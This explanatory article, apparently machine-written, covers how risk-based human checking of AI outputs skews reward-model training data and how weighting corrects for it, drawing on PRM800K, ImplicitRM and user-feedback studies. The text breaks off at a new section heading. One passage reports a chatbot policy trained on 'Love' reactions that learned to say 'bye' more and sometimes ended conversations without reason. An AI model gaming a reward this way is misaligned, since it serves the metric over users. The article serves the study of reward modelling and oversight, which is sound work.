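# What reward models and policies learn when humans check only the high-risk parts of AI outputs

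## How risk-based checking produces a skewed training set

In risk-based checking, human reviewers check only the parts of an AI system's output that an automatic score marks as likely to be wrong or harmful. Organisations that run large language models adopt it because the models write far more than people can read. A single long report may contain hundreds of factual claims, and checking one can take several minutes.

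Reviewers' labels are expensive, so developers like to use the same labels both to estimate how often the model makes errors and to train it to make fewer. Both uses suffer when reviewers read mostly suspicious passages, because they see a much higher rate of errors than ordinary output contains, and they see little ordinary output. Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the labelled data differ systematically from the data of interest. Survey researchers have long corrected for it by giving extra weight to the kinds of people they under-sampled. It is harder to say whether this correction also works when the labels are used to train a model.

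### From a long output to a trained model

First, a program cuts a long output into segments, each a checkable part such as a claim, a paragraph or a reasoning step. The size of the segments affects the quality of the labels. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) reports that when annotators marked the exact text containing each error, two annotators seldom agreed on where the error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a false or unverifiable statement. The paper therefore uses sentences as the unit for factual errors, and smaller units, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance and repetition.

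Before any human looks at it, each segment then receives a risk score, a number for how likely it is to be wrong or harmful. The score may come from the model's stated confidence, a separate AI checker or a dedicated classifier. It is used to decide who checks the segment, and whoever checks it gives the verdict. *RAGScope* (2026), a protocol for triaging answers that may stray from their source documents, sends high-risk answers to a reviewer or a stronger automatic verifier and lets low-risk answers pass if the operator tolerates the remaining risk.

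A selection rule uses scores to decide which segments humans check. A segment's inclusion probability is the chance that the rule sends it to a human for labelling. A strict cut-off gives every segment above the line a probability of one and every segment below it zero. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies a less strict rule, in which an expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest, called spot-checks. Under either rule, nobody learns whether an unreviewed decision was wrong.

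Reviewers label the segments they receive. Developers usually use these labels to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs, and then use its scores to train another model. A reward model that scores each step of an output separately is called a process reward model. PRM800K is a public collection of human labels on steps in mathematical solutions, made for training such models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a simple way to train with segment labels, which is to rate each segment, fit the reward model to the ratings by regression or classification, and add up the segment scores to get the reward for the whole output.

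The policy is the language model that writes the outputs and is trained to earn higher reward. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a policy falsely writes that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, and that sentence gets a factuality reward of −0.5. The next sentence correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, and it gets +0.5. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write the kind of sentence that scored well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which adds a penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started from. Developers can also skip the reward model and use the human labels directly as rewards, but then an unchecked segment has no reward unless someone decides on one.

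While the policy trains, the reward model scores every segment the policy generates. The reward model often stays fixed during this stage, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A reward model trained mostly on suspicious segments is therefore used mostly to score ordinary ones. The trained policy then generates new outputs, and the cycle can start again with new segments and scores.

### Two uses of one set of labels

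An error rate is one number describing a fixed collection of segments. The standard way to estimate it is to give each reviewed segment an importance weight, which is one divided by its chance of being reviewed (its inclusion probability). A segment with a one-in-ten chance of review gets a weight of 10, so it represents itself and nine similar segments that nobody labelled.

Content platforms already use risk-based sampling at scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Items with high risk scores and many views are more likely to enter the daily sample, and Pinterest divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by the probability of drawing it. The labels come from a language model that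 Pinterest checks against human judgement, not from the risk score.

This works even if the risk score is inaccurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped AI models' answers by the confidence the models reported, drew random answers from each group and weighted each group by its size, which amounts to importance weighting. Many of the models were overconfident, one of them by 59.6 percentage points on a test with images. Yet in thousands of simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a text benchmark, the estimated accuracy showed almost no bias. Inaccurate scores waste some of the reviewers' time, but random sampling within the groups keeps them from biasing the estimate.

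Training asks for more than one number. A developer wants the reward model with the lowest population risk, which is the average loss over all segments, labelled or not; the loss measures how far a prediction falls from the right label. There is one such average for every setting of the model's parameters, and training searches for the setting that makes it smallest. With labels on only n of N segments, developers have two stand-ins to minimise:

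- unweighted loss = (1/n) × the sum of the losses on the n labelled segments
- weighted loss = (1/N) × the sum of (importance weight × loss) on the same n segments

Without weights, the training loss estimates the average loss on the mix of segments that reviewers see. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show that this is a biased estimate of the population risk (the expected loss over the full distribution of segments), so a developer who minimises it optimises the wrong objective. Suitable weights remove the bias for any model parameters fixed before the labels were seen.

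Training, however, uses the labels to choose the model's parameter setting. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, called overfitting bias, which their weights do not correct. A weighted loss can be a good estimate for each setting taken alone and still lead training to a poor one. They found that the correction could help simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful in training neural networks.

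van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, give another reason for caution. Weighting makes the weighted data match the population on average, but the labels themselves stay where they were, dense in some regions and thin in others. An average can survive thin coverage. A model that must tell one ordinary segment from another may need the detail that nobody collected. From here on, the question is whether a correction that repairs an estimate of the error rate also repairs a trained model.

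### A running example with 1,000 segments

Suppose a policy has written 1,000 segments. The risk score puts 100 of them in a high-risk group, where 30 contain errors, and 900 in a low-risk group, where 18 do. The true error rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. The reviewers know the sizes of the groups but not the error counts. They can check only 100 segments, and they choose 80 at random from the high-risk group and 20 at random from the low-risk group.

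| | High-risk | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Segments checked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers expect to find | 24 | 0.4 | 24.4 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.8 | about 0.022 | |
| Importance weight | 1.25 | 45 | |
| Expected errors after weighting | 30 | 18 | 48 |

High-risk segments make up a tenth of the output but four fifths of the labels, so they are overrepresented in the training set. The reviewers expect to find 24.4 errors per 100 labels, but using 24.4% as the policy's error rate would overstate it about fivefold.

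Each labelled segment is weighted by the inverse of its chance of review. A high-risk segment had an 80 in 100 chance, so each labelled one counts as 1.25 segments. A low-risk segment had a 20 in 900 chance, so each labelled one counts as 45. The 24 expected high-risk errors become 30 and the 0.4 expected low-risk errors become 18, for a total of 48. The same weights restore the proportions of the population, because 80 × 1.25 is 100 and 20 × 45 is 900. These results hold on average over many draws. In any single draw, each low-risk error found adds 45 to the count, so individual estimates vary widely.

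A precise estimate of the error rate depends mainly on random selection. If reviewers find 24 errors in the 100 segments they read, the other 900 segments could contain anywhere from no errors to 900, so the labels alone place the error rate between 2.4% and 92.4%. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind and stress that any greater precision comes from the sampling design. It also matters that the team set the inclusion probabilities itself, because, as van Tulder and Loog explain, a team that has to estimate afterwards how skewed its selection was can end up with unreliable weights.

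Researchers do use similar designs. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) studied software that redacts names, race and similar details from documents. The researchers grouped the documents by length, not risk, and aimed for 100 human reviews, with 80 from 2,081 short documents and 20 from 2,798 long ones. This gives weights of about 26 and 140. Because each document was drawn independently, the reviewers received 78 short documents and 25 long ones. The researchers still used the known selection probabilities in their estimates.

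Weighting cannot correct for segments that had no chance of review. Every kind of segment must have some chance, a condition called overlap. Suppose the reviewers read all 100 high-risk segments and nothing else. They find all 30 errors in that group, each with a weight of one, and estimate the overall error rate at 3.0%. This estimate omits the 18 low-risk errors, and more checks of the same kind would never find them. Farquhar and colleagues give the general result that the estimate falls short by the total loss on the ignored items divided by the size of the population. Here the shortfall is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

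A gap like this can matter little for an estimate but a great deal for a model. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which builds dollar-weighted measures from administrative texts, sampled texts with probability proportional to a measure of size, so 391 texts with a size of zero had no chance of being selected. Such texts probably add little or nothing to a total in dollars, but a classifier trained on the same labels would have to handle similar texts without having seen any examples.

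Securing overlap takes little effort. Pinterest adds a small constant to the risk term in every item's sampling weight, so even the safest-looking item can enter the sample. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a team with a fixed selection rule can occasionally ignore it and pick an item uniformly at random. In the running example, the 20 low-risk checks provide the overlap.

### Risk, uncertainty and random checks

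Risk is only one basis for choosing what to label. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) compares three methods. Relevance sampling selects the texts that the current classifier rates most likely to belong to the class of interest. If the class is "contains an error", this is selection by risk. Random sampling selects texts by chance. Uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale proposed, selects the texts whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. It is an early form of active learning, which means choosing examples to label by how much the model is expected to learn from them.

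A risk rule would put a segment with a 95% predicted chance of error at the top of the queue, while an uncertainty rule would rank it below a segment at 50%, because checking it would probably just confirm the prediction. When errors are rare, though, the two rules often pick the same segments. In the running example, the error rate is 30% in the high-risk group and 2% in the low-risk group. Since 30% is much closer to 50%, both rules would send reviewers to the high-risk group.

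"Uncertainty" can also mean the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, which differs widely from risk because models are often confidently wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which financial answers to review. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, selecting by the uncertainty visible in the output caught 7–25% of the confident errors, while small classifiers that used the model's internal states caught 26–40%. Better risk scores therefore catch more of these errors, but even the classifiers left most of them unreviewed.

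Random checks avoid the skew. If reviewers drew their 100 segments from all 1,000 with equal chances, every label would have the same weight, 10. But they would expect to find only 4.8 errors, which is not much to train on. In a more extreme case from Lewis and Gale, where one text in 1,000 belongs to the class and only 500 texts can be labeled, a random sample will usually contain no positive examples.

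*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI combined all three methods to train a classifier for harmful text. The team scored a large random pool of text from the company's live services, then gave labellers some random samples, some with scores above a threshold and some with scores nearest 0.5. About 40% of the samples chosen this way contained undesired content, against 3.4% of purely random ones. The team added the labels to the training set and repeated the process with the new classifier. The paper describes reweighting only to make the samples more varied, not to restore the original proportions. After three rounds, the classifier had still improved more in every category than one trained on random samples, when tested on text from the live services.

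## What a reward model infers about the segments nobody checked

In the running example, reviewers label 100 segments and leave 900 unlabelled. Developers can drop those 900 from training, or count them as correct on the grounds that nobody found anything wrong with them. They can also have another AI system label them, which introduces that system's own errors. The choice changes what the reward model learns to predict.

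### Dropping unlabelled segments or counting them as correct

A reward model trained only on checked segments learns the error rate among those segments. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) makes the same point about child welfare, where call workers decide which reports to investigate and only an investigation reveals the outcome. A model trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y for a case with features X given that someone chose to investigate it (D = 1), but the agency wants P(Y | X), the chance for any case with those features.

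These two chances are equal if, among cases with the same X, the decision to investigate is independent of the outcome. The running example meets this condition as long as the reward model can tell the risk groups apart, because reviewers drew segments at random within each group. On average, the model then learns the true error rates, 30% for high-risk segments and 2% for low-risk ones. A reward model that cannot tell the groups apart learns the inflated overall rate of 24.4%. Even when the model can tell them apart, its estimate of the low-risk rate is unreliable, because about two in three random samples of 20 low-risk segments contain no errors.

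When unchecked segments count as correct, a segment is labeled as an error only if it is wrong and a reviewer checked it. The reward model therefore learns the true error rate multiplied by the probability that a reviewer checks the segment.

| | High-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 30% | 2% |
| Inclusion probability | 0.8 | about 0.022 |
| Rate learned if developers drop unchecked segments | 30% | 2% |
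| Rate learned if developers count them as correct | 24% | about 0.04% |

High-risk segments are 15 times as likely to be wrong as low-risk ones, but this reward model learns a ratio of 540. It can also rank kinds of segment in the wrong order. Suppose 20% of quotations are invented, but the risk score misses them and reviewers check only 5% of quotations. Suppose also that 5% of dates are wrong and reviewers check 80% of dates. The reward model learns an error rate of 1% for quotations and 4% for dates, so it favours quotations, even though they are wrong more often. Policy training sometimes uses a similar shortcut. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) replaces unknown rewards with zero or the lowest possible reward.

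Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but cannot show that a patient is free of the others. If every positive case has the same chance of being labelled, dividing the learned rate by that chance gives the true rate, and the ranking of cases needs no correction. Risk-based checking deliberately breaks this assumption by making the chance of a label depend on how risky a segment looks.

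Bekker and colleagues also give a correction for cases where an error's chance of being labelled, e, varies but is known. Each found error counts as 1/e errors and as 1 − 1/e correct segments, a negative number. In the low-risk group, a found error counts as 45 errors and −44 correct segments. As with importance weights, the 0.4 expected errors found there become 18. The other 899.6 segments count as correct, and subtracting 0.4 × 44 leaves 882, so both totals match the true ones. A team needs negative weights only if it logs just the errors. If it also keeps the reviewers' "correct" verdicts, it can use ordinary importance weights on the checked segments.

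If we don't know how likely reviewers were to check each segment, we can't determine the true error rate from the data alone. Suppose a log shows errors in 1% of some kind of segment. Reviewers may have checked all of those segments and found a 1% error rate, or checked a twentieth of them when the true rate was 20%. Bekker and colleagues show that telling these cases apart requires an extra assumption, for example that the chance of a check depends on fewer features than the chance of an error.

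Knowing each segment's chance of being reviewed does not help with segments that reviewers never see. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when past decisions hide some outcomes, even if the data record everything that drove the decisions. When the checked and unchecked cases do not overlap, a model has to extrapolate from the checked ones, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions about how inputs relate to outcomes. They propose adding labels for cases that experts decide consistently. This is a more limited version of counting unchecked segments as correct, and it needs evidence that experts would agree, which a low risk score does not provide.

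### Selection on information the reward model cannot see

Risk scores often use information that is missing from the text. Suppose the scoring program looks up every claim in a source database and raises the score when the lookup fails, while the reward model reads only the claim. An output says that a bridge opened in 1932 and that a tunnel opened in 1934. The lookup fails for the bridge, whose date is wrong, and that claim gets an inclusion probability of 0.8. It succeeds for the tunnel, whose date is right, and that claim gets 0.1. The reward model cannot tell such claims apart, so the best it can do is give both a 50% chance of error.

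Over 1,000 such pairs, reviewers would label about 800 wrong claims and 100 correct ones. What the reward model learns depends on how the developers use these labels:

| Treatment of the labels | Weighted errors / weighted total | Learned error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unchecked claims, no weights | 800 / 900 | 89% |
| Drop them, weights estimated from the text | 1,778 / 2,000 | 89% |
| Drop them, recorded weights | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
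| Count them as correct | 800 / 2,000 | 40% |

The second row shows the result when a team has lost the inclusion probabilities and tries to reconstruct them. It trains a classifier to predict, from the text the reward model sees, which claims reviewers checked. Reviewers checked 900 of 2,000 claims that all look the same, so the classifier gives each a probability of 45% and a weight of about 2.2. Equal weights leave the ratio of wrong to correct claims at eight to one. A more powerful classifier would not help, because the lookup result is not in its input.

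The recorded weights are 1.25 for the wrong claims and 10 for the correct ones, which turns 800 and 100 into 1,000 and 1,000. These weights work because the recorded probability already reflects the effect of the lookup, and once the program has set that probability, chance alone decides whether a reviewer sees the claim. On average, each claim then counts once in the loss (0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1), and nobody needs to know why its probability was high or low. The method requires that the selection rule draw claims with the recorded probabilities and that none of those probabilities be zero.

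With recorded weights, the reward model can learn the right average for claims that look alike, but it cannot learn to tell them apart. Developers would have to give it the lookup result as an input. It could then learn the correct answer for both kinds of claim in this example, even without weights, but the lookup would have to run on every segment the policy writes during training.

Survey statisticians call a sampling design "informative" if the response is still related to the sampling weights after accounting for the model's inputs. *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (Iparragirre, Barrio and colleagues, 2023) reports that most researchers advise against ignoring the weights in that case, and that it is often hard to know whether a design is informative. Whether a design is informative depends on the model as well as the sampling plan. The lookup rule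 is informative for a reward model that reads only text, but not for one that also gets the lookup result. Iparragirre and colleagues built artificial populations from two Basque surveys, drew 500 samples from each, compared logistic regressions with and without weights, and favored using the weights.

A team can use recorded probabilities only if they are still in the data at training time. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that standard data pipelines strip out such columns, and recommends keeping the weights through every step and using them in the training loss. The paper also shows why a test set drawn the same way as the training set can hide the problem. Using a US health survey that deliberately over-samples older people and minority groups, the researchers trained two classifiers to predict diabetes, one with weights and one without. On an unweighted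 test, both scored 0.782 on a measure of how well a classifier ranks people with the disease above people without it. On a weighted test, which represents the US population, the weighted classifier scored 0.830 and the other 0.809. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that weighting improved the classifier, but any improvement did not show up in the unweighted test.

Outside AI checking, the selection probabilities are usually not recorded. A judge who grants bail leaves no record of the chance that the same facts would have led to another decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) models the decision as depending on recorded features X and unrecorded features U, both of which may be related to the true label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies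 the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups. If selection depends only on recorded features and overlap holds, the data determine this trade-off exactly. If selection can follow any pattern, the data give only a range of possible answers. For the error rate of the bridge and tunnel claims, that range is 40% to 95%.

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because people choose which items to rate and nobody knows their reasons. Research on these systems offers two partial remedies. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that assumes the true probability of an item being rated lies within a set distance of the estimate and works out the consequences. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that correct the estimated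 probabilities using a small set of unbiased ratings, which are expensive to collect. In risk-based checking, spot-checks drawn at random from all segments would provide this unbiased data.

### When reviewers compare two outputs

Many reward models learn from comparisons. A reviewer reads two outputs written for the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a reward r and sets the chance that a reviewer prefers output A to output B at

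P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If A has a reward of 1 and B has 0, the model predicts that reviewers prefer A 73% of the time. If a skew in the labels lowers both rewards by 2, the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. A distortion that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way, because both outputs answer the same prompt. For example, if reviewers see far more medical questions than cooking questions, any resulting error in the general level of medical scores doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to the same medical question.

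A distortion tied to content does not cancel. Suppose the skew lowers the reward only for outputs that contain statistics, and A contains statistics while B does not. A's reward then drops to −1 and the predicted probability that A is preferred falls to 27%, so the reward model scores B higher even though A is better.

The lookup rule can produce this kind of distortion. Suppose there are 2,000 pairs, each with one answer that gives a specific date and one that stays vague. In half of the pairs the date is right and reviewers would prefer the dated answer. In the other half it is wrong and they would prefer the vague one, so overall the two kinds of answer deserve the same reward. But the lookup fails more often on wrong dates, so reviewers see 800 of the pairs with a wrong date and only 100 of those with a right one. The dated answer wins 11% of these comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model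 fits this by placing its reward 2.08 below that of the vague answer (the natural logarithm of 100/800). This penalty cancels when both answers contain a date, but when only one does, the reward model favours the vague answer. Importance weights based on each pair's recorded inclusion probability restore 1,000 wins for each side and bring the difference in reward back to zero.

Pairs that nobody compared have no natural default label. Counting them as ties would shrink the differences between learned rewards, most strongly for the kinds of pairs that reviewers seldom see. If reviewers prefer A to B 73% of the time but compare only a tenth of such pairs, the reward model would learn a preference for A of about 52%.

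This protection only partly applies to segment scores. When developers add up segment scores to get the reward for an output, an equal error in every segment's score produces a total error that grows with the number of segments. A long answer and a short answer to the same prompt then have different total errors, which do not cancel when the answers are compared.

### Learning from answers that users copy or like

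Some developers use user behavior as feedback instead of assigning reviewers. A user who copies an answer or clicks a heart probably found it good, and this feedback is cheap and plentiful. But most users do nothing, which can mean that the answer was bad or that they had no reason to react.

Meta has tested what happens when missing feedback counts as a negative label. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of messages get. They used a million examples, raised the share of loved replies to 10% and labelled the rest zero. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions among real users.

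But predicting reactions is different from judging quality. Users tend to react when they close a friendly conversation, and they rarely give a Love reaction to a refusal, even a justified one. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals. When Han and colleagues trained a policy with the largest weight on this reward, Love reactions rose by 28%. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the policy sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction.

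In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (ICML 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues present ImplicitRM, a method for separating the quality of an answer from the user's readiness to react. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is in the habit of acting on answers of that sort. Either condition can hold without the other, so every answer falls into one of four groups.

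| Group | User likes the answer | User is disposed to act | Copy observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A copied answer must belong to the positive and active group. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other groups, so ImplicitRM estimates the probability that it belongs to each. One small network estimates p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the chance that the user is disposed to act. Leaving out small constants that stabilise the calculation, the probability that an uncopied answer is positive and passive is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt). With p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, this is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. The reward model's loss then weights the answer 43% as good and 57% as bad. A second loss uses the same group probabilities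 to train the estimate of t. Training alternates between recalculating the probabilities and updating both networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on users' true preferences if the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities depend on p, which the reward model is being trained to predict. The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of whether they are disposed to act, but people who love an answer may well be more inclined to save it.

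The data show only the product of p and t. If users copy 30% of some kind of answer, p could be 0.6 with t at 0.5, or 0.3 with t at 1, or 1 with t at 0.3. Bekker and colleagues suggest that the chance of a label should depend on fewer features, but both networks in ImplicitRM read the same representation of the text. Bekker and colleagues also find that a model can bring a loss with the same weights as ImplicitRM's to zero by calling every answer good. They recommend retraining with their unbiased correction when good and bad examples are hard to separate. ImplicitRM may avoid these bad solutions in practice, but its proof does not rule them out.

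Wang and colleagues used three public datasets with explicit ratings, so the true labels were available for testing. They took helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity of harm from PKU-SafeRLHF, split each at its median into good and bad, and hid labels to imitate user feedback. They then trained small networks on top of a fixed language model and compared ImplicitRM with 15 other methods. The naive method counts every uncopied answer as bad. Others use estimated importance weights, methods for positive and unlabelled data, or methods for noisy labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

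| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers count as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Estimated importance weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Older methods that allow for good answers among the uncopied ones also achieve most of the improvement over the naive method. ImplicitRM adds a smaller gain, and on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback a competitor had a lower average absolute error. The poor result for importance weights is weak evidence about assigned checks, because that method had to estimate its weights and still treated uncopied answers as bad. The naive method performs worst when feedback is rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 below ImplicitRM's when users reacted to 10% of good answers, and about 0.10 below when they reacted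 to 90%.

The better reward models also produced safer policies. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two language models, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge their answers to harmful requests. The policy based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.838 for safety on HarmBench with the naive reward model, 0.906 with the best competitor and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM also came first on two other safety tests and with the second policy.

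It is uncertain how far this carries over to real users, because the simulation left out the selection bias that motivated the method. Wang and colleagues point out that users copy good factual answers but rarely copy good conversation. In the simulation, however, a user's chance of acting depended only on whether the answer was good. The researchers then hid good answers at random to reach the desired rate, so a good answer's topic did not affect its chance of staying visible. The results are good evidence that ImplicitRM handles missing positive labels, but much weaker evidence that it handles feedback that favours some kinds of content.

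Assigned checks avoid most of these difficulties. When the software picks a segment, it can store the segment's inclusion probability, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. Reviewers also record when a segment is correct, whereas a user who does not copy an answer gives no verdict.

Teams can still lose this advantage if reviewers may skip segments, because a segment is then less likely to be labelled than to be assigned to a reviewer. If reviewers skip half of the low-risk segments that call for specialist knowledge, for example, each labelled one should have a weight of 90 instead of 45. The team has to estimate the skipping rate from what it knows about the segments. If reviewers skip for reasons that nobody records, such as a source that will not load, the team faces the same problem as with user feedback. Teams can keep the recorded probabilities accurate by passing each skipped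 segment to other reviewers until someone gives a verdict.

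## How reward models trained on selected labels have performed

Several teams have trained reward models on deliberately selected labels without weighting them to restore the original proportions, and they generally report that selection helped. These results are only indirect evidence about risk-based checking. In most of the experiments, an AI system supplied the labels, and the outputs were mathematical solutions, short chat answers or recordings of software agents at work. None of the teams compared human labels on risky segments of long texts with human labels on random segments. The OpenAI classifier for harmful text described earlier comes closest, because people labelled texts that the team had chosen partly by risk.

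### PRM800K and convincing wrong answers

An early example is PRM800K, the dataset used to train a process reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative.

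The team used the reward model to choose what people labelled. For each problem, they generated many solutions and, of those with a wrong final answer, showed labellers the ones that the current reward model scored highest. Barring a grading error, such a solution contains a mistake that the reward model missed. They did this in ten rounds, retraining the reward model on all the latest labels between rounds.

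PRM800K's labellers saw wrong solutions that the reward model had scored highly. A program could find these because the maths problems have known answers. Ordinary risk-based checking can miss such solutions if it treats low reward scores as the sign of risk, because reviewers then mostly see solutions that the reward model already scores low. A long factual report has no answer key, so a team would need some other sign that a high-scoring passage is false, such as a failed source lookup.

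Because of the selection, only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, reached the right answer. But 74.1% of the steps were correct, since a wrong solution can contain many sound steps before its first mistake. The same selection can therefore distort labels on whole outputs much more than labels on segments. Lightman and colleagues judged PRM800K too biased towards wrong answers to be the only training data for an outcome reward model, which judges a solution as a whole. They instead trained that model on 100 random solutions per problem, and found that a mixture of random and PRM800K solutions did no better.

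In the main phase, labellers also stopped at the first mistake, so later steps had no chance of being labelled. This breaks the overlap condition, but it did little harm here because the team scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. One clearly detected mistake therefore gives a solution a low score regardless of the later steps. In a factual report, a false claim in one paragraph may not affect whether the next paragraph is correct, so the same stopping rule would leave many independent claims unlabelled.

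On 500 test problems drawn at random, the reward model trained on PRM800K picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The candidates were ordinary outputs of the GPT-4 model, so training on a skewed set did not make the reward model useless for ordinary solutions. But the result cannot show that selection helped, because the two reward models were trained on different types of label and different amounts of data.

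A reward model can also do well at picking the best of many candidates even if it gives many correct solutions low scores. Suppose 600 of the 1,860 solutions are correct and the reward model wrongly gives half of them low scores. It still passes the test if any of the other 300 ranks first. These errors matter more when training a policy, because every correct step that gets a low score makes the policy less likely to write similar steps.

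To isolate the effect of selection, Lightman and colleagues ran a simulation in which the large reward model replaced the human labellers and smaller reward models learned from its labels. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong, included to keep the set from containing too many wrong answers. The team estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labelled solutions to train an equally good reward model.

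At the largest size, 200 solutions per problem, the reward model performed slightly below the trend. The team's best explanation is that the selected solutions lacked variety, since 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 available. The team also tried retraining the selector as labels accumulated, but the process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. Risk-based checking could run into the same problem, because a team would naturally want to update its risk score with each new batch of labels.

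The simulation is also limited because the large reward model that supplied its labels was trained on PRM800K. If the skew in PRM800K distorted that model's labels, the distortion would have entered both the selected and the random training sets, so comparing them could not reveal it.

### Selecting solutions the reward model is unsure about

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, chose which solutions to label by the reward model's uncertainty. Their method, ActPRM, gives one network many small output layers, each of which makes its own prediction about every step. ActPRM selects a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the layers' predictions differ by more than a small amount. QwQ-32B, an AI reasoning model, labels the selected solutions, and the reward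 model trains only on those.

In an experiment with 100,000 maths problems, ActPRM scored 0.673 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. It matched a reward model trained on all the labels while using half as many, and it beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3 percentage points. Duan and colleagues chose the confidence and disagreement limits by comparing the ProcessBench scores of twelve combinations, so the headline result is somewhat inflated. But most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

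A larger experiment began with more than a million unlabelled solutions. ActPRM discarded 47% of them as too easy, and QwQ-32B labelled the other 563,030. To test whether the selection itself helped, the researchers trained one reward model on 256,000 solutions drawn at random from the uncertain part and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The same AI labelled both samples. The reward model trained on uncertain solutions did consistently better on ProcessBench.

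This is good evidence that labelling uncertain solutions improves a reward model more per label, at least when the labeller is a strong AI model. However, ActPRM cannot find mistakes that all its output layers are confidently wrong about, because it never sends those solutions for labelling. The PRM800K team looked for exactly these mistakes. ProcessBench may contain some of them, but a benchmark score does not show how many appear in a policy's ordinary output.

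Duan and colleagues also trained a similar reward model on PRM800K. It scored 0.560 on ProcessBench, against 0.750 for the final version of ActPRM. The two training sets also differ in size, the problems they cover and the models that wrote the solutions, so the gap can't be attributed to human labels or PRM800K's selection rule alone.

### Sending people the comparisons an AI probably got wrong

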